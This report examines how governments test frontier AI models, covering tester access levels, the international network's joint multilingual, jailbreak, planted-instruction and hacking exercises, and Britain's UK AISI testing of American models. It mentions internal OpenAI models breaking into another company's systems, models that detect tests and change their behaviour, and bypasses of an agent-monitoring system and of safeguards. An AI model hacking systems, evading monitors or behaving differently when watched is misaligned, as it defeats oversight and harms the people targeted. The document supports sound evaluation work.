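# Institutional design for frontier AI model testing across countries

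## What frontier model testing involves and who does it

Frontier model testing examines what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. The models that count as frontier change as better ones appear. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An evaluation is one structured test of a model. It can be a set of questions with known answers, an attempt by experts to bypass the model's safeguards (red-teaming), or a long task that the model must carry out alone in a simulated setting.

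Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it, when a bad result can still change the release. Developers test their own models, and private firms and research groups test them too. Since 2023, several governments have also set up public institutes to evaluate advanced AI models. None of this testing certifies that a model is safe. Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that Britain's institute does not aim to declare any system safe. The science of testing is probably too young for anyone to do so credibly.

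### What a tester can see

How much a test can find depends heavily on how much access to the model the developer gives the tester. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access by depth. At the shallowest level, the tester gets no access before release and must use the public product. That product refuses many dangerous requests and limits how many requests a user can send, so the tester may learn much about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them.

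With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the model's answers, and sometimes also the reasoning it writes out before answering. A tester assessing hacking ability, for example, could tell the model to break into a practice machine. If it fails, the tester can use the written reasoning to help judge whether the model was unable to do it or declined to try. The developer may also supply a version without the training that makes the model refuse requests. This lets the tester see more of the model's behaviour, but it is still black-box access because the tester cannot see the model's internal workings. Black-box testing can miss dangerous abilities because nobody can try every prompt, and an ability may appear only in response to one that the tester never thought of.

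Grey-box testers get partial access to the model's internals. They might train the model further on solved security exercises and find a skill that prompting alone never brought out. Or they might see the probability the model gave each possible next word, which helps expose near misses. A model with a one-in-fifty chance of making the right move will fail all ten of a tester's attempts about four times in five, and so look incapable, but an attacker with two hundred attempts would very probably succeed.

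White-box access is full access to a model's internal activity, training signals and safety filters. It lets a tester look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the internal activity to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Developers have reason to be wary, because the same tools could help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or bringing testers on site.

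Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week.

In 2026 some testers began to get access to the developer as well as to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March an employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that act through software tools), and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Prompting a model from outside would not have revealed them, because they were in the monitoring system. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research,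 spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had broken into another company's systems. Although they were working inside OpenAI, they could not query the model involved, which ordinary black-box access would have allowed.

### One test, five tasks

Testing involves five tasks: choosing what to test, getting access, running the tests, interpreting the results and acting on them. A developer that tests its own model does all five. When outsiders take part, different parties tend to handle different tasks.

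Suppose that an American company has finished a new model, and a British institute wants to know whether the model could break into a corporate network without human help. This hypothetical example takes some of its details from a similar test that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in December 2026.

**Choosing what to test.** Whether a model can hack is too vague a question to test, so somebody has to decide what the target is, where the attacker starts and which defences are running. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask what result would change it. Here the result is for people who defend networks, so the testing institute chooses a well-protected office network. It may need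 help to build one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI built its simulated network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

**Getting access.** Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements, so the American company decides whether to hand over the model, how early, and with which safeguards off. The company's own government may also try to influence that decision. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

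**Running the tests.** The institute connects the model to the simulated network, gives it a goal and lets it work on its own. In Zero Energy, the goal was administrative control of the research systems. The models had no login details for the network, and the builders had not planted a route in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

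Technical settings at this stage can greatly affect the result. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network in spring 2026, it capped each run at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at the cap, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might well have got further.

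The organisation that runs a test need not be the one that designed it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it depends on. An institute can lack the means to run the tasks it writes, or have no say in the design of those it runs.

**Interpreting the results.** Even if the imagined model took over the network every time, the institute could not say whether it could do the same to a bank. Zero Energy had automated protection software but nobody watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Failures are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network,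 so its ability to attack industrial systems remains largely unknown.

Testers can also reach conclusions that seem to conflict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In UK AISI's tests, the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, so both findings may be right, but an official who had read only one would have an incomplete picture.

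Testing also requires a definition of what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's own framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A British test result may therefore be judged against an American company's definition. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the International AI Safety Report's finding that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Reassuring results from such models therefore deserve less trust than alarming ones.

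**Acting on the results.** The company can delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or repair a flaw. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) cites this as an example of outside testing that led to security improvements. A cyber agency can warn the public. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A regulator can issue orders if the law allows it. The institute in the imagined case can do none of these things itself and has to persuade somebody who can. An expertise-authority gap exists when no single body can both test models and decide what to do about the results.

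Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Zero Energy is a partial exception because a public institute chose the question and built the test, although the institute still needed OpenAI's models.

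### Why testing crosses borders

Developers in the United States and China build most frontier models, but people use them almost everywhere, so most governments are dealing with models built outside their jurisdiction. A good test in one country is useful in many others because the underlying model is often the same. However, it cannot fully replace local testing. Adan and colleagues note that models produce more harmful content in languages with little data, so safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

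Open-weight models make the problem harder. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and can monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Once copies circulate, nobody can recall them.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they are not far behind the best closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate covers hacking only, and UK AISI considers the seven-month figure, which comes from its simulated networks, weaker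 evidence than the four-month one. Even so, testing a closed American model now also gives a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to download within a year.

Open weights also give foreign institutes the deepest kind of access to a model, free and without needing permission. But they usually get this access on release day, too late for their findings to stop the release. UK AISI, for example, planned to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Testing such a model before release requires cooperation from the developer, and perhaps from the developer's government.

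### How testing institutes arose

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI models in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to Kore and Dhawan, the United States announced its own institute the same month and Japan followed in early 2024. The American institute then signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these agreements the first of their kind.

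Governments announced an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. By the Paris summit of February 2025, political interest had shifted towards economic gain. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month and dropped bias from its remit. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre took its present name in autumn 2026. The international network removed "safety" from its name in late 2025. Testing for hacking ability continued under all of these names.

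The main bodies at the end of 2026 are:

- **UK AISI**, the British government's testing institute, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- **CAISSI**, the US Commerce Department's testing centre and the American government's main point of contact for companies on voluntary testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
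- **The EU AI Office**, the European Union's regulator for general-purpose AI models, which also has evaluation duties.
- **CnAISDA**, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that dates from February 2025.
- **CAC**, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of AI services offered to the Chinese public.
- **The Network**, in full the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union, with Britain as coordinator.

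### The choices in any design

Designers of a testing system have to decide how many bodies should test models. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and public institutes compete for them with much richer companies. Each extra tester also takes up the developer's staff time and adds another place where secrets could leak. But a single tester's mistakes may go unnoticed, and the two readings of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a lot can depend on one team's choice of target.

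Countries must also decide what kind of body should do the testing. A government agency has a defined place in the state and can more easily handle classified material. An association brings together experts from several institutions that may each be too small to do the work alone, but it may be unable to make commitments on behalf of its members, let alone its government.

Whether to give a testing agency legal power is a separate choice. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site from the early days of the institutes, contrasts the EU AI Office, which can request information from developers and impose sanctions, with institutes that depend on companies' consent. Relying on consent may make the relationship more cooperative, but a company can withdraw it. A regulator with legal power still needs staff who can run demanding tests and understand the results.

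Finally, a testing body needs rules about what it shares and with whom. The developer needs enough detail to fix a problem, and a cyber agency needs enough to warn the public. A foreign institute may want the test itself so it can repeat the work. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get around safeguards. Results can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to national security, so a body may have findings that another government badly needs but no authority to share them.

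## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

A government that receives test results from another country has to decide how far to trust them. Public institutes have studied this most directly through the Network, where they test the same models together and compare their methods. The Network has published three of these exercises, which ran between October 2024 and July 2025.

### Members, mission and powers

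The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are testing institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and support for countries at every level of development to take part.

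The statement is not binding. In it, members "plan" and "intend" to take steps, share results "as appropriate" and act "in line with our mandates". No member has to test a model, share its findings with the others or act on them. The Network has no power over developers either, so a member that wants access to a model before release must rely on its own agreements or its country's law.

When the network changed its name in late 2025, it also narrowed its stated purpose. The 2024 statement had included suggesting ways to minimise harm. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, issued after the members met in San Diego, describes a group concentrating on the science of measurement.

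In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement about evaluation and five open questions. NIST also announced the list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was apparently still involved, although it had not taken part in the third joint exercise. In July the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. According to UK AISI, further guidance will focus particularly on AI agents. The Network does not seem to have published any new joint tests in 2026. Adan and colleagues, who searched up to October, found none later than the July 2025 exercise.

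### The pilot of November 2024

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test items with known answers). Their technical staff met weekly. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, partly to learn how the platforms might work together.

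One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean.

The teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to two settings. One was the limit on how much text the model could write. A model that reasons in writing may run out of room before it reaches the answer. The other was the parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the text. If the program looks in the wrong place, it marks a correct solution as wrong. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

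The model's apparent error rate fell by about six points, from 10.1% to 3.8%. Well over half of the mistakes first counted against the model were faults in the test. A rule for models scoring above 90% would have covered this one in Washington but not in Singapore. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than the stated margins of error would suggest, possibly because the British team used different worked examples.

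The second benchmark produced a wider spread of scores, this time without anyone making a mistake. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines how much of what the model says is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time refining their instructions and got 82.7. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting. Either could be the right number to report, depending on what the reader wants to know.

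For the third benchmark, MMMLU, the American institute tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute gave the worked reasoning examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may explain part of the gap.

The members knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were too easy to reveal much about a strong model. They wanted to practise testing together, and an easy test on a freely available model worked well for that. Because the pilot used easy tests, it is only weak evidence of how much institutes would disagree on a hard test of a dangerous capability. They would probably disagree more, since a hard test has more settings to get wrong.

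### The multilingual and cybersecurity tests of February 2025

The second exercise had two strands. UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran its evaluations, France contributed its own benchmark, and Japan and South Korea translated test material. Singapore and Japan led the other strand, which tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts from about 700 English ones. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking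 (attempts to get a model to break its rules).

Singapore ran the prompts on both models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the member institutes reviewed the answers in the languages they knew, and their verdicts overrode the third model's where they disagreed. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, on slightly different computing set-ups. Some of this expertise came from outside government. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names five research groups that Australia drew on, including a university institute and a unit of the national science agency.

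On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than the English results, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of them. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In the Japanese institute's results, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

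The results on the judge model matter more for anyone who wants to reuse another institute's scores. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge scored the answer as safe because of the warning.

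Even these figures overstate the judge's performance, because most answers were easy to classify. The Japanese institute published the full breakdown for 400 answers from each model. For one model, human reviewers found 81 answers unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the other, they found 30, and the judge flagged 11. The judge flagged no answers that the reviewers had accepted. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, while the human reviewers found 20%.

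The human verdicts also varied with the reviewer and the country. A French and an English reviewer saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but the French reviewer thought a reader could act on the answer and the English reviewer thought it was too vague. Canada handled Cantonese, and its reviewers judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Translation could also change the question. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent.

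Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, trying several judge models and sets of instructions, and repeating the tests. They ran their own tests only once in each language, after three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar results. They also recommend that reviewers work blind. In this exercise, reviewers could see which model had written each answer and how the judge model had assessed it, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's.

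### The agent tests of July 2025

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest so far. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on hacking.

#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore tested two models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks per language in English and eight other languages. This round added Hindi and left out Cantonese and Malay. The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed no one. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as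 sending information to a contact who shared a name with someone else.

The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller one passed about 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. The highest of these figures is below the figure for the worst category in the February exercise. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe.

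Pass rates are also hard to interpret here because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution. The French institute found that the larger model passed 92% of the privacy tasks with a planted instruction but only 31% of those in which the user asked for harm. It concluded that pass rates should be read separately for each type of task, which seems right.

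On sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that the models were no more careful in Farsi. They often tried to do the harmful task and then failed to operate the translated tools. A government that saw only the score would wrongly conclude that the smaller model was more careful in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

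Two judge models assessed the agents this time. Human reviewers disagreed with one of them on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. Sometimes a judge passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans. Agents' records are longer and harder to assess than single answers, so one would expect more disagreement than in February. The organisers also improved the method by keeping the judges' verdicts out of the reviewers' main worksheet, which may explain part of the rise.

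#### Hacking

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Intercode with 79 tasks and Cybench with 40 harder ones. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into or decoding a practice system. The institutes ran Cybench with software written by the American testing centre, which was not taking part. Success is much easier to score than in the fraud tests because the agent either finds the string or does not.

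The three institutes began from a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else they varied. In one comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Rewording the instructions had no clear effect on overall success. Neither did removing a tool, since the agents usually found a way to work without it.

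Single attempts were unreliable. There were 45 Intercode tasks, out of 79, that Model F solved on some attempts and failed on others, and 39 for Model E. Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leak results came from one run per language, which is another reason to treat small differences in them with caution.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this might not hold for stronger models, and it did not hold for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A limit that is high enough for one generation of models can therefore lead testers to underestimate the next.

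Faults in the test environment may have caused many of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this error. The search was crude, and a better agent could have worked around most of the faults, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

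The report, which had dozens of contributors from nine institutes, also contradicts itself about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F's. The recommendations at the end swap the two models. The data support the detailed analysis, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature. Anyone who read only the recommendations would adjust the wrong model.

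### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. Their 29 records cover ten members in three exercises, except the United States in the third.

The joint tests separate authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on. They also split design authority into two kinds. An institute may set the rules, deciding which harms count, how to score the answers and how to analyse the results, or it may contribute tasks, data or languages under rules somebody else has set. An institute that controls both the design and the infrastructure can repeat its evaluation next year on a newer model, but one that controls only the design has to find somebody willing to run it.

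Adan and colleagues counted the exercises in which each institute had each role. The table gives their counts, starting with the institutes that ran models most often.

| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or added to the design | Any recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
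| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every exercise the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's part in the design grew, however. In February 2025 it reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and by July it was also writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests in July that others had designed.

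Adan and colleagues point out that national wealth does not explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and its role was much like Kenya's. Permission cannot have been the obstacle in February either, because both models had downloadable weights. Canada and Kenya may have lacked the computers or the staff, or they may have agreed to a sensible division of labour, but the documents do not show which.

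There is a good case for having one institute run all the tests, because it costs less and avoids the kind of mismatch found in the pilot. But the pilot's teams found Singapore's problem only because two other institutes had run the same test. When Singapore runs all the languages on one platform, a similar fault could affect every result without any result looking odd. The separate runs by Japan and Australia in February gave some protection against this, but only for two languages.

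Adan and colleagues also note that automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the instruments. Kenya, which handled Kiswahili, had no documented model runs, and India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not in the Network. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the unreliable scoring, and the February results give further reason for caution. Japanese had the worst disagreement in the February exercise, although Japan co-led it and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least. A shortage of training data in some languages, or the difficulty of particular tasks, could explain much of the July pattern. Still, native speakers are the most likely to notice when a scorer goes wrong, so it would help if they could change the scorer.

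All of this evidence comes from published documents. "Not documented" in the records means that no report mentions a role for the institute, though it may have had one. Reports tend to describe the leads' work more fully than that of other participants. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records are effectively blank. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which may change the findings for Canada and Kenya in particular.

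### Whether one institute can rely on another's results

These exercises suggest that an institute can often rely on another's results if it gets more than the score. The three pilot teams reached closely matching figures on GSM8K once they had seen each other's code and logs. None of them could have known from the scores alone which team was wrong.

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should report their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and should include estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled how flexible a template for these reports should be or how much to disclose.

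The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a useful distinction between scoring answers and generating them. Scoring should always follow the same criteria, or the comparison is between scorers rather than models. The way evaluators prompt a model can vary with their purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may understate another's ability. By that standard, Singapore's first GSM8K score was an error that needed correcting, while the three SQuAD2.0 scores measured different things. An institute that receives a score therefore needs to know whether the testers wanted to measure the model's best performance or its ordinary behaviour.

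Under the guidance, evaluators should also check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. Adan and colleagues recommend doing this for each language. The Japanese figures suggest also checking the unacceptable answers separately, because an automated judge can agree with humans on most answers and still miss half of the unacceptable ones.

Some test results apply across countries better than others. A hacking result should carry over fairly well if the test environment worked, because whether an agent found a hidden string does not depend on the country. But judgments about whether an answer is harmful can depend on local law, the language and the reviewer, so an institute would do better to borrow the test and have its own people judge the answers.

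The joint exercises and guidance do not settle the case that governments probably care about most, a warning about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The exercises used mostly public benchmarks and mostly models that anyone could download, so a member that doubted the results could in principle repeat the work. With an unreleased model, only an institute that has the developer's permission can do that. The guidance is also least detailed for this case, because it covers automated tests with ready-made questions but not agent evaluations, attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results.

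Two members, the UK and Canada, have since sought closer cooperation outside the joint exercises. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published in October, they agree to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The commitment to explore these is weak, but Canadian staff working alongside UK AISI could see how it gets its results, including the settings and failed runs that published scores leave out.

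## Britain's testing of American models

Outside the Network's joint exercises, UK AISI tests closed American models before their release. The companies allow this, but events in 2026 showed that their permission is not enough if the US government objects.

### How the institute works

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the British government's science department. No law requires a company to give it a model. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about giving the institute statutory powers by saying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

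A Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit calls the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and think it has recruited well despite paying less than private companies. By February 2024, a few months after its founding, AISI had taken on 23 researchers and hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford.

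In its early years the institute worked closely with its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two agreed to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In 2025 both were still working on the same companies' safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the institutes' voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the testers deep access to their systems.

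The version of a model that UK AISI needs before release depends on what it is testing. For the hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a version with the cyber safeguards off. To test the safeguards themselves, the institute needs them on. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, UK AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent weeks trying to break its safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

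The December 2026 test on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, gives an idea of the institute's capacity. The successes came from 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The models had no internet connection for looking up a method, so they worked out their attacks by experimenting on the network and building their own tools.

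At the median costs that UK AISI published, the 23 successful runs would come to only roughly $7,000 in model use. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute's experts had planned to use it for several months, but the models solved it the first time. The main constraint is therefore probably the shortage of people who can build new tests faster than models learn to solve them.

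UK AISI called the results a floor for the models' abilities, since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them. That seems fair, but it is less certain that the results are a floor for attacks on real companies, because the test network had no human defenders and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. The next version will test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. All three models tested so far came from OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other companies' models.

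### What it publishes and who acts on it

The institute publishes technical reports on some of the models it tests, along with broader findings. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government announced in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The report estimated that the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026, after the institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, the government was warning business leaders that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months.

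The institute does not give outsiders a full list of what it has tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked which companies had given it early access to their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This protects companies' release plans but makes it hard for outsiders to tell if the institute loses access.

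The GPT-6.2 Astra results became public about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already seen them when he gave a speech on AI the day before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter safeguards against hacking. It is unclear how much the British findings influenced those safeguards.

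On the day of publication, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice based on the findings. It told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

It is harder to tell what happens when the institute finds a fault that a developer does not fix. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026 in which a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have yielded instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested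 both models but neither confirmed nor denied the finding. Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Both accounts could be true if the methods the institute found were narrower than that.

The peer wanted UK AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch, and the minister again pointed to existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed a different remedy in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises it as a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release. UK AISI would remain a technical body, and the new regulator would hold these powers.

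Parliament had its own difficulty getting access to the institute. In September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. He wrote that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date in the recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### The dispute over access in 2026

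#### June: the order on foreign nationals

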